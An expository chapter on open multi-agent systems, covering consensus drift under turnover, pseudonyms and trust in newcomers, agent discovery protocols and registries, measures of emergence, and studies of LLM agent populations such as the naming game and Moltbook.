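Ten agents each have an opinion about the fair price of a printer. They talk until all of them hold the average. One agent then leaves, a newcomer arrives with an independent opinion, and the group averages again. It does not matter who left, because everyone held the same opinion by then. If m is the old agreed price and z is the newcomer's opinion, the new agreed price is

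m′ = 0.9m + 0.1z.

Each replacement multiplies the weight of the founders' opinions by 0.9, so after k replacements that weight is 0.9^k. It falls below half after seven replacements and is about 12% after twenty. If the longest-serving agent always leaves first, no founder remains after ten replacements, but the founders' opinions still carry about 35% of the weight in the agreed price.

The agreed price never settles. Let s² be the variance of newcomers' opinions, which measures how widely they are spread, and let V be the variance of the agreed price in the long run. Each replacement keeps 0.9 of the old price and adds 0.1 of an independent opinion. Variances scale with the square of these weights, so

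V = 0.81V + 0.01s²,

which gives V = s²/19. For a group of N agents, the same calculation gives V = s²/(2N − 1). If newcomers' opinions typically differ from their average by $10, the agreed price will typically be about $2.29 away from it. The ten agents agree completely after each discussion, yet what they agree on keeps drifting.

Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, reach the same formula as a special case of a more realistic model. They point out that the variance is lower than s²/N, the variance of the average of N fresh opinions. The agreed value includes the opinions of agents that left long ago, so it effectively averages more than N opinions.

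In their general model, agents have only limited time to talk. At each step, a random agent is replaced with probability p. Otherwise two randomly chosen agents meet and both adopt the average of their opinions. In the long run, the expected variance of opinions within the group is

s² · 2p(N − 1) / (p + 2N − 1).

With ten agents and p = 0.1, nine meetings take place between replacements on average, and the variance within the group is about 9.4% of s². The agents' opinions typically differ from the group's average by about $3.

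For a large group, this expression approaches s²p, which does not depend on N. Hendrickx and Martin argue that p should stay about the same as a group grows, because doubling the number of agents roughly doubles both meetings and departures. The variance of the group's average, however, falls towards zero as the group grows. A large open group can therefore have a very steady average opinion while its members permanently disagree.

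Changing membership is a problem for methods that assume a fixed group. Standard proofs show that a fixed group of agents will reach consensus if they keep averaging their values for long enough. Assuming a fixed group is reasonable when agents rarely join or leave, but a large group takes longer to finish a task and is also more likely to gain or lose a member in any given period, as Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues note in *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (2020). If each of 1,000 agents stays for 1,000 hours on average, one leaves about every hour.

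Departures cause two further difficulties for agents computing something together. A departing agent may take information that the others still need, and its departure may change the correct answer. Suppose agents pass on the highest bid they have heard so far, and the agent that made it leaves. The others will keep repeating a bid that no longer exists unless they can discard old information. Monnoyer de Galland and colleagues conclude that keeping an approximate answer up to date may be better than using a method that would be exact only if the membership stopped changing.

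### Newcomers that copy existing practice

The drift depends on newcomers bringing their own opinions. If every newcomer adopts the agreed price on arrival, then z = m and the price never changes. The group can then replace all its members many times and still keep the exact price the founders agreed on.

Most real newcomers are somewhere between these cases. Suppose each newcomer's opinion is 90% the existing price and 10% its own judgement. In a group of ten, each newcomer's own judgement then makes up only 1% of the agreed price, and the founders' weight after twenty replacements is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The long-run variance is s²/199, the same as in a group of 100 whose newcomers judge independently.

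Copying preserves errors just as well as good judgement, so a group has to choose how quickly to discard both. If the founders set the price $5 too high, independent newcomers remove most of the error within twenty replacements, but newcomers that copy 90% of the price leave more than $4 of it.

Groups of AI agents can forget in another way. If every newcomer runs on the same model and receives the same instructions, they may all arrive with nearly the same opinion. The variance s² is then close to zero, so the agreed price stops drifting and moves steadily towards the price that model tends to suggest. After twenty replacements, the model's price makes up 88% of the agreed price. The group has learned almost nothing from its new members, although the result looks like a stable consensus. The founders' practice survives only if the operator writes it down for newcomers to read, and getting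 fresh judgement requires recruiting different models.

### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

So far, an agent's past has been visible only through its opinions. In a market, agents also want to know how a stranger treated its previous partners, but they can find out only if the stranger has kept the same name.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a large population in which participants meet at random, sometimes make mistakes, and can take a new name whenever they like. The ink market, where two agents can write reports on sellers for each other, illustrates their argument. If both write, each gains $2. If only one writes, the writer loses $1 and the other gains $3.

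Suppose the market keeps a public record for each name, and agents refuse to cooperate with anyone who has a bad record. If names are free and everyone trusts newcomers, the records have no effect. An agent can fail to write, take its $3, and return under a new name. It gains $3 in every round, whereas an honest agent gains $2, so honest agents will soon stop writing too.

The market can prevent this by making each newcomer take a loss in its first round. The newcomer must write a report for an established partner, which does not write one in return. The newcomer loses $1, and the others then treat it as established. An established agent that cheats still gains an extra $1 in that round, but it must start again under a new name. It then loses $1 in a round where it would have gained $2, so its next round is $3 worse. If p is the probability that it stays in the market for another round, honesty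 is at least as good as cheating when 3p ≥ 1. With p = 0.9, cheating gains $1 now and loses $2.70 on average in the next round.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement in their model achieves much more cooperation than one in which agents distrust newcomers. Agents that reasoned better would therefore still distrust them. As long as agents can change names freely, a newcomer's clean record is no evidence of good behaviour, because an agent that had behaved badly under another name would have the same record.

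Honest newcomers bear the cost, which rises with turnover. When a newcomer meets an established agent, their owners gain $2 in total, instead of the $4 they would gain if both agents wrote. Each agent bears this cost for about a tenth of its time if agents stay for ten rounds on average, and for half its time if they stay for only two.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to avoid this. The market could charge for each new name and trust newcomers immediately. In the ink market with p = 0.9, a fee of about $1.11 would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a fee keeps out agents that would have gained only a little from joining. Alternatively, the market could give each participant one free name that it cannot replace. Friedman and Resnick show that encryption could let an intermediary issue such names without learning who uses which.

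The second remedy is harder to apply to AI agents than to people, because an operator can start a thousand agents in an afternoon. If each agent counts as a new participant, new names are as easy to get as before. The market would have to limit names by operator, so that all of an operator's agents share the consequences when one of them cheats.

### How AI agents find and join one another in 2026

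To hire an unfamiliar agent, an agent has to find it, learn what it can do and agree with it on how to exchange messages. Ruan describes several protocols that companies and developers have proposed for this.

In April 2025, Google and more than 50 partners released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents built by different companies find and communicate with each other. An agent that offers a service publishes an "Agent Card", a file listing its name, address, skills and login method. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives progress reports and results. Neither agent needs to reveal its internal workings, which fits Dignum and Dignum's point about standard interfaces.

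A2A is often used alongside the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how agents access tools and data. Another protocol, x402, lets agents pay each other small amounts for services. With these protocols, the coding team could find an outside agent to run a security test, give it the task, pay it and end the arrangement, without either operator having planned the collaboration.

Agents also need a way to find help, such as a registry, which is a searchable list of agents or of things agents can do. Ruan counted more than 10,700 skills published by community members on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. A registry reverses the contract net, in which a manager broadcasts each job and waits for bids. Instead, agents that offer services advertise in advance, and agents that need help search the list. Searching uses fewer messages than broadcasting, but the entries can be out of date or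 false.

ClawHub, an open registry, also shows the risk of trusting newcomers. Anyone can publish skills there without permission, and Ruan reports an attack involving 1,184 malicious ones. Registry operators could require new publishers to earn trust, for instance by limiting their skills to harmless actions until other users have checked them.

It is much harder to see agents leave than to see them join, so estimates of turnover based only on registrations will miss most departures. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents, but Ruan cites an analysis by Yee and Sharma in which only about 12% of them were active during the period studied. The rest might have left for good, or their operators might have stopped them or not used them for a while.

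Several proposals would give agents identifiers that work across platforms. The Agent Network Protocol, for example, uses decentralised identifiers. Each holder has a secret cryptographic key and can use it to prove that a message came from the same holder as before, without relying on a central authority. This stops a stranger from exploiting an agent's reputation, unless the stranger steals the key. Theft is a real risk for any such scheme. Ruan mentions a data breach at Moltbook that exposed 1.5 million access tokens, the codes agents use to prove who they are.

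A decentralised identifier lets an agent keep a good reputation, but it does not solve Friedman and Resnick's problem, because an agent with a bad reputation can usually get a new identifier at little or no cost. To stop this, someone would have to limit how many identifiers each operator can have or make each one expensive.

Certificates could help honest newcomers. Sifakis (2026) suggests in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that certified abilities provide a basis for trust, as a driving licence does, because they show that someone has evaluated the agent against a standard. A certified agent might not have to accept worse treatment while it builds a reputation. But a certificate is evidence about the version the evaluators tested, and an operator can quickly replace the model behind an identifier. A useful identifier would therefore have to record such changes, so that other agents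 could decide how much of the old reputation the new model deserves.

Sifakis is sceptical that protocols such as A2A and MCP will do much by themselves. They provide channels between agents, but they do not settle what agents should communicate, why they would choose to, or how to make their interactions reliable. Ruan adds that individual projects handle identity internally and very few coordinate with one another. An agent with a long and honest record on one platform may therefore have no record when it joins another. Well-behaved agents lose their good record by leaving, while badly behaved ones can easily start again elsewhere.

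## What emergent collective behaviour is and how it is measured

Emergent collective behaviour is a pattern that arises from the interaction of a group's members and that nobody specified for any of them. For example, a coalition of six buyers may collapse when one leaves and the other five follow, although nobody planned the collapse and no buyer's instructions mention it. Writers disagree about how hard it must be to derive a pattern from the members for it to count as emergent. It can also be hard to tell whether agents are influencing one another or merely behaving alike.

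### Weak and strong emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) describes a system by its parts, a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next, and large-scale states that consist entirely of the parts' states. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the outside conditions but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. Some starting patterns are easy to work out. A square of four living cells never changes, and a five-cell "glider" moves one square diagonally every four steps. But another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off gliders. The only known way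 to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run the game, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

The definition allows the number and identity of the parts to change, and Bedau treats the flow of parts through a system as one of the system's external conditions. A market can therefore have weakly emergent patterns while its members join and leave.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about its parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau criticises a related notion, in which the whole influences its parts in a way that doesn't come from the parts themselves. He finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and argues that no active scientific research depends on it.

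AI researchers need only the weak sense of emergence to study how groups of agents behave. The behaviour of a group of language-model agents follows from the model, the prompts, the code that passes messages and the random numbers used to pick words. An engineer with a complete record of these could in principle rerun the group and get the same result.

Bedau's strict test is too demanding for everyday use, though. By that test, the price spiral between the two shop programs is not weakly emergent, because prices rise by a fixed factor each round and a simple formula gives the result after any number of rounds. Yet testing each program separately could not have revealed the spiral, and a regulator would want to know that. For most practical purposes, a pattern is worth calling emergent if someone who studied the members one at a time would miss it.

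### Emergent, unintended and surprising

A pattern is intended if the system's designers wanted it. For example, they might want agents to settle on a common date format but leave them to find one. The resulting format would be both emergent and intended. If a typing error in a shared prompt makes every agent quote prices in the wrong currency, the pattern is unintended but not emergent, because the prompt specifies it for each agent.

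Chalmers defines weak emergence partly by surprise, as a phenomenon that is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. In an older note included in the same essay, he calls emergence a psychological property. Surprise depends on the observer, so a pattern could stop being emergent once people had seen it often enough. Bedau's definition avoids this, since even a being with unlimited computing speed would still need to simulate the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson that a definition based on what can't be derived is still about knowledge, not about the world. Experimenters can leave this dispute open, because a population forms a convention by the same process in the fortieth run as in the first, even though the result is no longer surprising.

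### How a convention forms in the naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a population comes to share a word or custom. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language-model agents play it. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025. In the main version, 24 agents play as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
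2. Each agent reads a list of ten letters in random order, along with a record of its last five encounters, including both players' choices and its own score.
3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.

Ashery and colleagues prompted each agent to maximise its own points, without mentioning that it belonged to a population. An agent gained by matching its current partner, but nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama.

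Early matches are rare, because two agents choosing at random from ten letters agree one time in ten. The outcome depends on how agents respond to success and failure. In a version with two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its choice 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. With two letters, switching means adopting the partner's choice. So when a letter gets slightly ahead by chance, it produces more matches, and agents that fail to match it switch to it. Its lead then grows until every agent uses it.

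With three of the four models, populations agreed on one letter by the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

### A bias that appears only after some play

When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, populations always settled on A, which individual agents had strongly preferred from the start. The result was less obvious when the only options were Q and M. The table shows how often a Llama 3.1 agent chose M.

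| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| One encounter, averaged over the four possible histories | 48.7% |
| Two encounters, averaged over the eight most likely histories | 56.3% |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but the third is not. After two failures, the agent favours M. If it has played M against Q and then Q against M, it chooses M next 84.8% of the time. With the mirror-image history, an impartial agent would choose Q just as often, but this agent chooses Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents then meet M more often, which makes them more likely to use it, and the population usually ends up with M.

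Ashery and colleagues conclude that a population can have a strong collective bias even when its members have none individually. This holds if individual bias is measured by the members' first choices. But the figures in the table show how one agent responds to particular histories, so a tester who tried the right histories could have found the bias without running a population.

Two letters and five remembered encounters give 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories, which is manageable, but ten letters give 100⁵, or ten billion. Running the population shows which histories occur. A safety test that asks each agent one question with an empty memory would miss this kind of bias.

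### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also started populations in complete agreement on one letter and then added committed agents, which always played the other letter. If there were enough committed agents, the rest of the population switched. Otherwise the population stayed mixed.

The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2% in one population running on Llama 3, which is a single agent in a group of 48, to 67% in one running on Llama 2, which is a majority. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

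Much of the variation comes from the collective bias. It takes fewer committed agents to replace the letter that the population disfavours than the one it favours. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the disfavoured letter without any committed agents. The fact that everyone follows a convention therefore doesn't show whether it is very stable or close to collapse.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

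In another experiment, which awarded no points, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents a choice between two options with arbitrary names such as k and z. Half the agents started with each option. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's current choices and stated which option it supported. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree, although it called the other agents "friends". *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and Öz (2026) reported it that August in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

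Let m be the first option's lead, or the share of agents that support it minus the share that don't. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option closely follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority.

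Suppose 60% of the agents support the first option, so m = 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses that option with probability 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, so the majority tends to grow. Once it reaches 77%, the next agent joins it with probability 96%. The dividing line is β = 1, below which a lead fades. The same formula describes magnets, in which each atom tends to align with the rest.

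Full agreement requires a stronger pull, because otherwise a few agents will keep choosing the other option. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below this value, the expected time to reach agreement grows exponentially with group size.

For most models, β also fell as groups got larger, so each of these models had a critical group size above which agreement was practically impossible. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. In a separate simulation, 150 Llama agents had to split up whenever they failed to agree, and they kept splitting until the groups were small enough to reach agreement.

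Critical size increased roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. That trend is based on only a handful of models, and the time that 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree was measured in a single run. All the models date from mid-2024 or earlier, so their critical sizes are a poor guide to those of current agents.

There are two explanations for why β falls in large groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduced the formula and found that agents recognise a strong majority, such as 75 to 25, in a list of any length. Only weak majorities become harder to detect as the list grows, so the limit is perceptual. De Marzo and colleagues instead link the decline to the social setting and the prompt, because the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks at any list length. Both could be right if a model can count a list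 when asked but doesn't count carefully when choosing an opinion. The perceptual explanation would also explain why 200 agents could agree in the naming game, where each agent reads at most five past encounters.

De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The agents never had to divide up work or resist a majority that was wrong. They had almost no information other than the majority's choice, so it is not surprising that they followed it.

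### What the whole predicts and the parts do not

A group whose members do different things that fit together is harder to spot than a convention, which is easy to see because everyone does the same thing. Some researchers look for such groups with mutual information, I(X; Y), a measure from information theory of how much X reveals about Y, which Tran and Kiela also used. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

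Suppose two agents staff a marketplace's dispute office, and each works either the morning shift (0) or the evening shift (1). Call their shifts X₁ and X₂. The office is open all day only if the agents work different shifts, so

Y = X₁ XOR X₂,

where Y is 1 if the office is open all day. If each agent picks a shift by tossing a coin, knowing one agent's shift says nothing about Y, since the other agent is equally likely to match it or not. Knowing both shifts settles the question. Each agent alone therefore provides 0 bits about Y, and the two together provide 1 bit. Information that only the combination provides is called synergistic.

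Information can also be redundant or unique. If both agents always work the same shift, either one's timetable tells a customer when to come, so the information is redundant. If only the first agent handles refunds, its timetable provides unique information about when to ask for one. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to divide the total:

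I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Under one proposal, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. The data provide only three equations for the four unknown terms, so researchers must first choose a definition of redundancy, and no single definition suits every case. They must also choose what counts as a part and which outcome to predict.

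To study behaviour over time, researchers ask what the group's present state predicts about its future. Suppose the two agents pick new shifts at random each day, except that they always keep to the previous day's pattern. If their shifts differed yesterday, they differ today, and if they were the same, they are the same again. Half of all such pairs have different shifts. Let Vₜ record whether the office is open all day on day t. One test of emergence subtracts what the individual agents predict from what the whole predicts:

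Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − I(X₂,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

The score is positive because today's coverage predicts tomorrow's perfectly, while neither agent's shift predicts it at all. The test is based on the theory in *Reconciling emergences* (2020), which treats causation in observational data as the ability to predict. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that the state of the whole makes the agents do anything.

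The test's scores do not always match the ordinary idea of emergence. Chalmers says a good definition should exclude XOR gates, because their properties follow obviously from those of their parts. The shift example is almost as simple, yet it gets the highest possible score. A settled convention gets a very low one. Suppose 24 agents have agreed on Q in half of all runs and on M in the other half. Any one agent's choice then predicts the group's next choice perfectly. The test subtracts this shared bit of information once for each agent, so the score is 1 − 24 = −23 bits. The test can show that a group's members complement one another, but a low score does not rule out emergence.

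### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used these ideas to test groups of ten agents. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

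Agents that all reason in the same way usually get stuck. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 123. If they all start in the middle of the range, at 25, their total is 250, which is too high. They narrow the range together until they alternate between 12 and 13, which give totals of 120 and 130. To succeed, three agents must guess 13 while seven guess 12, so they have to start choosing different numbers without discussing who picks which.

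Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also had its own character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third condition added an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Riedl calls this a "theory of mind" prompt, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

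| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Stable differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |
| Sets of three agents predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, synergy means that two agents' guesses together predict their next guesses better than either does alone. If no group had any synergy, about 5% would pass this test by chance, and all three figures are well above that. The evidence from the Ψ test is weaker, because only about 3.5% of groups passed it individually and the case for emergence depends on pooling the results of all the groups.

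The theory-of-mind groups had the least synergy between pairs but were the only ones whose members moved predictably with the group. Riedl found that three agents predicted the group's next error no better than the best pair among them, so the predictability came from agents aligning with the group rather than from three-way cooperation.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. This makes sense, because agents need to aim at the same target and make different guesses. But synergy, redundancy and success develop together during a game, so it is hard to tell which causes which. All the results also come from a single task.

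### Copies that only look coordinated

Most groups of AI agents contain copies of one model, often with the same prompt, so the agents may behave alike without influencing one another. For example, a thousand copies might each read the same news report and switch to the same supplier, which could look coordinated. The naming-game populations that chose A are a real case, since their agents would largely have agreed without meeting.

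To answer the objection, a researcher has to show that the pattern depends on interaction. The three studies do this in different ways.

Ashery and colleagues measured the agents' first choices, before any of them had played. When the options were Q and M, these choices were evenly split, yet the populations later agreed on one, so a shared preference for one letter can't explain the agreement by itself. The researchers also shuffled the order of the letters so that the agents could not agree simply by picking the first on the list.

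De Marzo and colleagues shuffled the names of the options. The option called k in one step might be called z in the next, so a model's bias toward the letter k would not consistently favour the same option. Shuffling works only for mild biases. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models' bias toward "yes" was so strong that shuffling did not remove its effect.

Riedl compared the real groups with scrambled data. In one version he swapped guesses among agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles. In another he reordered the rounds, which disrupts how agents respond to one another over time. He also simulated agents that all follow the same simple halving strategy, to see how much apparent coordination comes from shared feedback alone.

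The last comparison, with simulated agents, was the hardest to pass. When the analysis sorted guesses into three categories instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups had more synergy between pairs than the simulated agents would produce. So the sceptic may be largely right about the plain and persona groups. The theory-of-mind result is also fragile, because those groups failed when Riedl corrected for simple time trends instead, which he attributes to sparse data.

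Imperfect copies that receive the same signals and respond with some random variation can produce a false positive for synergy. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfect copies that always act together provide only redundant information, so they can't produce one.

None of the three studies mixed different models in one population, which Ashery and colleagues suggest as a next step. Mixing models would help to show whether the collective bias comes from the agents' influence on each other or from their similarity. If the preference for M reflects a quirk that all copies of Llama 3.1 share, adding other models should weaken it. Influence and similarity are even harder to separate on an open platform, where agents share news and prompts and nobody can restart the population.

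### Whether emergence marks off societies

Lee and colleagues require a society to have scale and complexity, including emergent patterns, but unified systems can have emergent patterns too. Riedl's agents all try to hit one target and have no interests of their own, yet some groups developed distinct roles that nobody assigned.

Emergence alone does not make a system a society, because emergent patterns can also occur within a single agent. Riedl and Rosas describe research that measured synergy between attention heads, which are components inside a language model. Synergy was concentrated in the model's middle layers, and disabling the most synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. Untrained models did not have this structure.

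The naming game falls between the two kinds of system. Each agent seeks its own points, but when two agents meet they always gain or lose together, so their interests don't conflict. Lee and colleagues consider the individual objectives and scale of these populations underdeveloped. The experiments therefore show that agents can develop a custom without a central authority, as a society must, but they don't show how agents with opposed interests would settle on one.

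Emergence does not make a group an agent. A population that agrees on M may have no goal as a group. An experimenter could test for one by making M less rewarding than Q and seeing whether the population moved to Q as a whole, or stayed with M because no agent could gain by switching alone.

Unified systems and societies still differ in who can judge an emergent pattern to be a fault. Suppose a group of agents settles on an awkward date format. If one company owns them all, it can decide the format is a fault and correct it. In a market, the format may suit some owners and inconvenience others, and those who benefit have a reason to keep it.

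In a company's own system, a committed agent, meaning one that always uses a different format, is either broken or part of a deliberate plan to change the convention. In an open market, any owner can send in committed agents to promote a format that suits its own software. Newcomers with no stake in the format would probably learn the existing one quickly, since naming-game agents nearly always switched after a single failed encounter. A convention could therefore survive a complete change of membership but still be replaced if one owner sent in enough committed agents.

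## Whether present AI populations behave as societies

Researchers can restart a laboratory population, such as the agents in the naming game, as often as they need. Since January 2026, they have also been able to observe populations of AI agents that nobody set up as an experiment, and have built simulated worlds in which agents die and others replace them. To judge whether any of these populations is a society, we need to know whether the agents have goals of their own and whether contact between them has lasting effects.

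### Who takes part in Moltbook

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to write on it. They post in topic communities called "submolts", comment on posts and vote on them, while people watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) explains that an agent joins by registering with an API key, a code that lets a program use the site, and can choose whether to link its account to a human operator. Most members also work elsewhere, for instance as personal assistants or coding agents. To leave, an agent only has to stop posting.

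*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) provides the fullest record of the platform, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents, collected between 27 January and 6 October 2026. Those agents make up about 12% of the 1.5 million registered accounts that the paper uses for comparison. But registrations kept growing, and *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) gives a total of 2,852,409 on 3 March. By that count, only about 6.5% of accounts have ever posted or commented.

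The number of owners is smaller still. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. Nothing prevented a script from registering accounts in bulk. Ten accounts that agree may therefore all serve the same person, so counting owners is more useful than counting accounts when asking whose goals the agents serve. Comment totals are misleading too. Spam programs had flooded 0.8% of posts, but those posts held about 10 million comments, roughly half of the collection's total.

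The number of agents active on Moltbook each week has also fallen by more than 90%, from a peak of about 124,000 during the launch. By October, only a few dozen new agents were starting to post each day, although the site still received about 10,000 posts a day. This is closer to dispersal than to turnover, because few newcomers have replaced the agents that left.

### How much people steer the posts

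An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook follows text files its owner wrote. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these files set out the agent's beliefs, personality, posting rules and habits of engagement, and some owners leave it much more latitude than others. The paper concludes that such an agent is more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor. An agent told to "take part in discussions about gardening" would be autonomous enough for Lee and colleagues' definition of a society, but one told to promote a particular product in every comment probably would not.

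The timing of posts gives some evidence of more direct human control. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that activity peaks during North American and European business hours, and infers that people trigger most of the posting. But OpenClaw runs on users' own machines, so the pattern could also arise because owners turn off their computers at night. *MoltNet* (2026) cites a study by Li that used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity and found that people had started many of the platform's viral phenomena.

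De Marzo and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify how autonomous the agents are, but argue that there are far too many posts and comments for people to be controlling each interaction. This is compatible with Li's finding, because a person can start a topic with one post and agents can then write thousands of replies without further help. A viral story on Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents choose to talk about, but the replies may still show how agents respond to one another.

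### Whether agents answer one another

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these responses experimentally by having their own agents, disguised as ordinary Moltbook members, post tasks with known answers. Some posts contained very hard questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Others contained school arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts spread across comments by several of these agents. In the simplest posts, an agent started a count and asked others to continue it.

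| Task | Posts | Posts with no response | Quality of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | Correct answer in at least one comment on 4 of 35 questions |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the count |

Across all the exam questions, discussion threads reached the right answer 0.14% of the time. Two language models working alone, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 7.0% and 15.7%. Nearly all of this gap arose because most questions received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, the threads got three right and the two models got five and seven, a difference too small to show that discussion made the agents worse. The arithmetic task gives a clearer result. Hardly any agents tried it, but those that did could combine facts from several comments.

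Li and colleagues conclude that Moltbook resembles a bulletin board of independent broadcasts. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that its members rarely help a stranger with a task. An agent that works for its owner has little reason to answer someone else's exam question. People on a social network might ignore the question too, and the experiment had no human comparison group. The audience was much smaller than the two million agents the study mentions, since that figure counts registrations.

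Ordinary conversations on the platform are a better guide, and they are shallow too. The same researchers found that threads on even the most popular posts averaged only 1.5 levels of replies. Discussions with at least 25 comments have a little more structure. De Marzo and colleagues found that their typical depth was three levels and that only 13.2% consisted entirely of direct replies to the post. But they estimate that a discussion with ten times as many comments is only about 1.3 times as deep, while its widest level has nearly 13 times as many comments. Most of the additional agents reply to the original post or to an early comment, and long exchanges are rare.

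### What the 6.7% success rate measures

The best-known figure for cooperation on Moltbook is a 6.7% success rate in cooperative tasks, which Ruan cites from *Molt Dynamics*, by Yee and Sharma. Yee and Koh (2026) report the same rate in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* and explain how they calculated it. Their population was also the same size, with 90,704 active agents observed between 28 January and 20 February.

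Nobody gave these agents a task. Yee and Koh searched 60,045 technical threads for those that had at least three agents, at least five comments and a technical keyword, and that lasted at least half an hour. They found 164 and scored each from 0 to 1. Including code was worth 0.3, the length and tone of the comments 0.3, tests for the code 0.2, and code without syntax errors 0.2. They counted a thread as successful if it scored at least 0.5, and about 11 of the 164 did.

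Under this formula, a thread without code can score at most 0.3, so three agents that correctly diagnosed a fault in plain English would have failed. A thread with tidy code could succeed even if the code solved nothing. The 6.7% is better understood as the share of technical conversations that produced something resembling software.

The collaborative threads also scored 0.88 standard deviations below single-agent threads of similar length in the same communities, which is a large difference. Yee and Koh warn that the problems that attract several agents may be harder to begin with, so the comparison does not show that working together lowered the agents' performance. It also gives no sign that working together helped.

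### Whether contact changes what an agent does later

Agents could influence one another over time even if their replies are brief. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for such influence in Moltbook's first weeks. The study used a language-processing tool that turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts that have similar meanings.

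In one test, the researchers checked whether agents were influenced by the posts they commented on. They compared each of these posts with the commenting agent's previous 20 posts and its next 20. On average, the later posts were no more similar to it than the earlier ones, and the results were much the same when the researchers substituted a random post from the same day.

In a second test, the researchers looked at whether approval changed what agents posted. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the most and least popular, and checked whether its next ten were closer to the popular ones. The later posts were no closer than when the researchers shuffled the popularity scores at random. Agents also did not drift towards the platform's average content, and the most active agents changed least. The few agents that received the most attention differed from day to day, so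 the platform had no lasting leaders.

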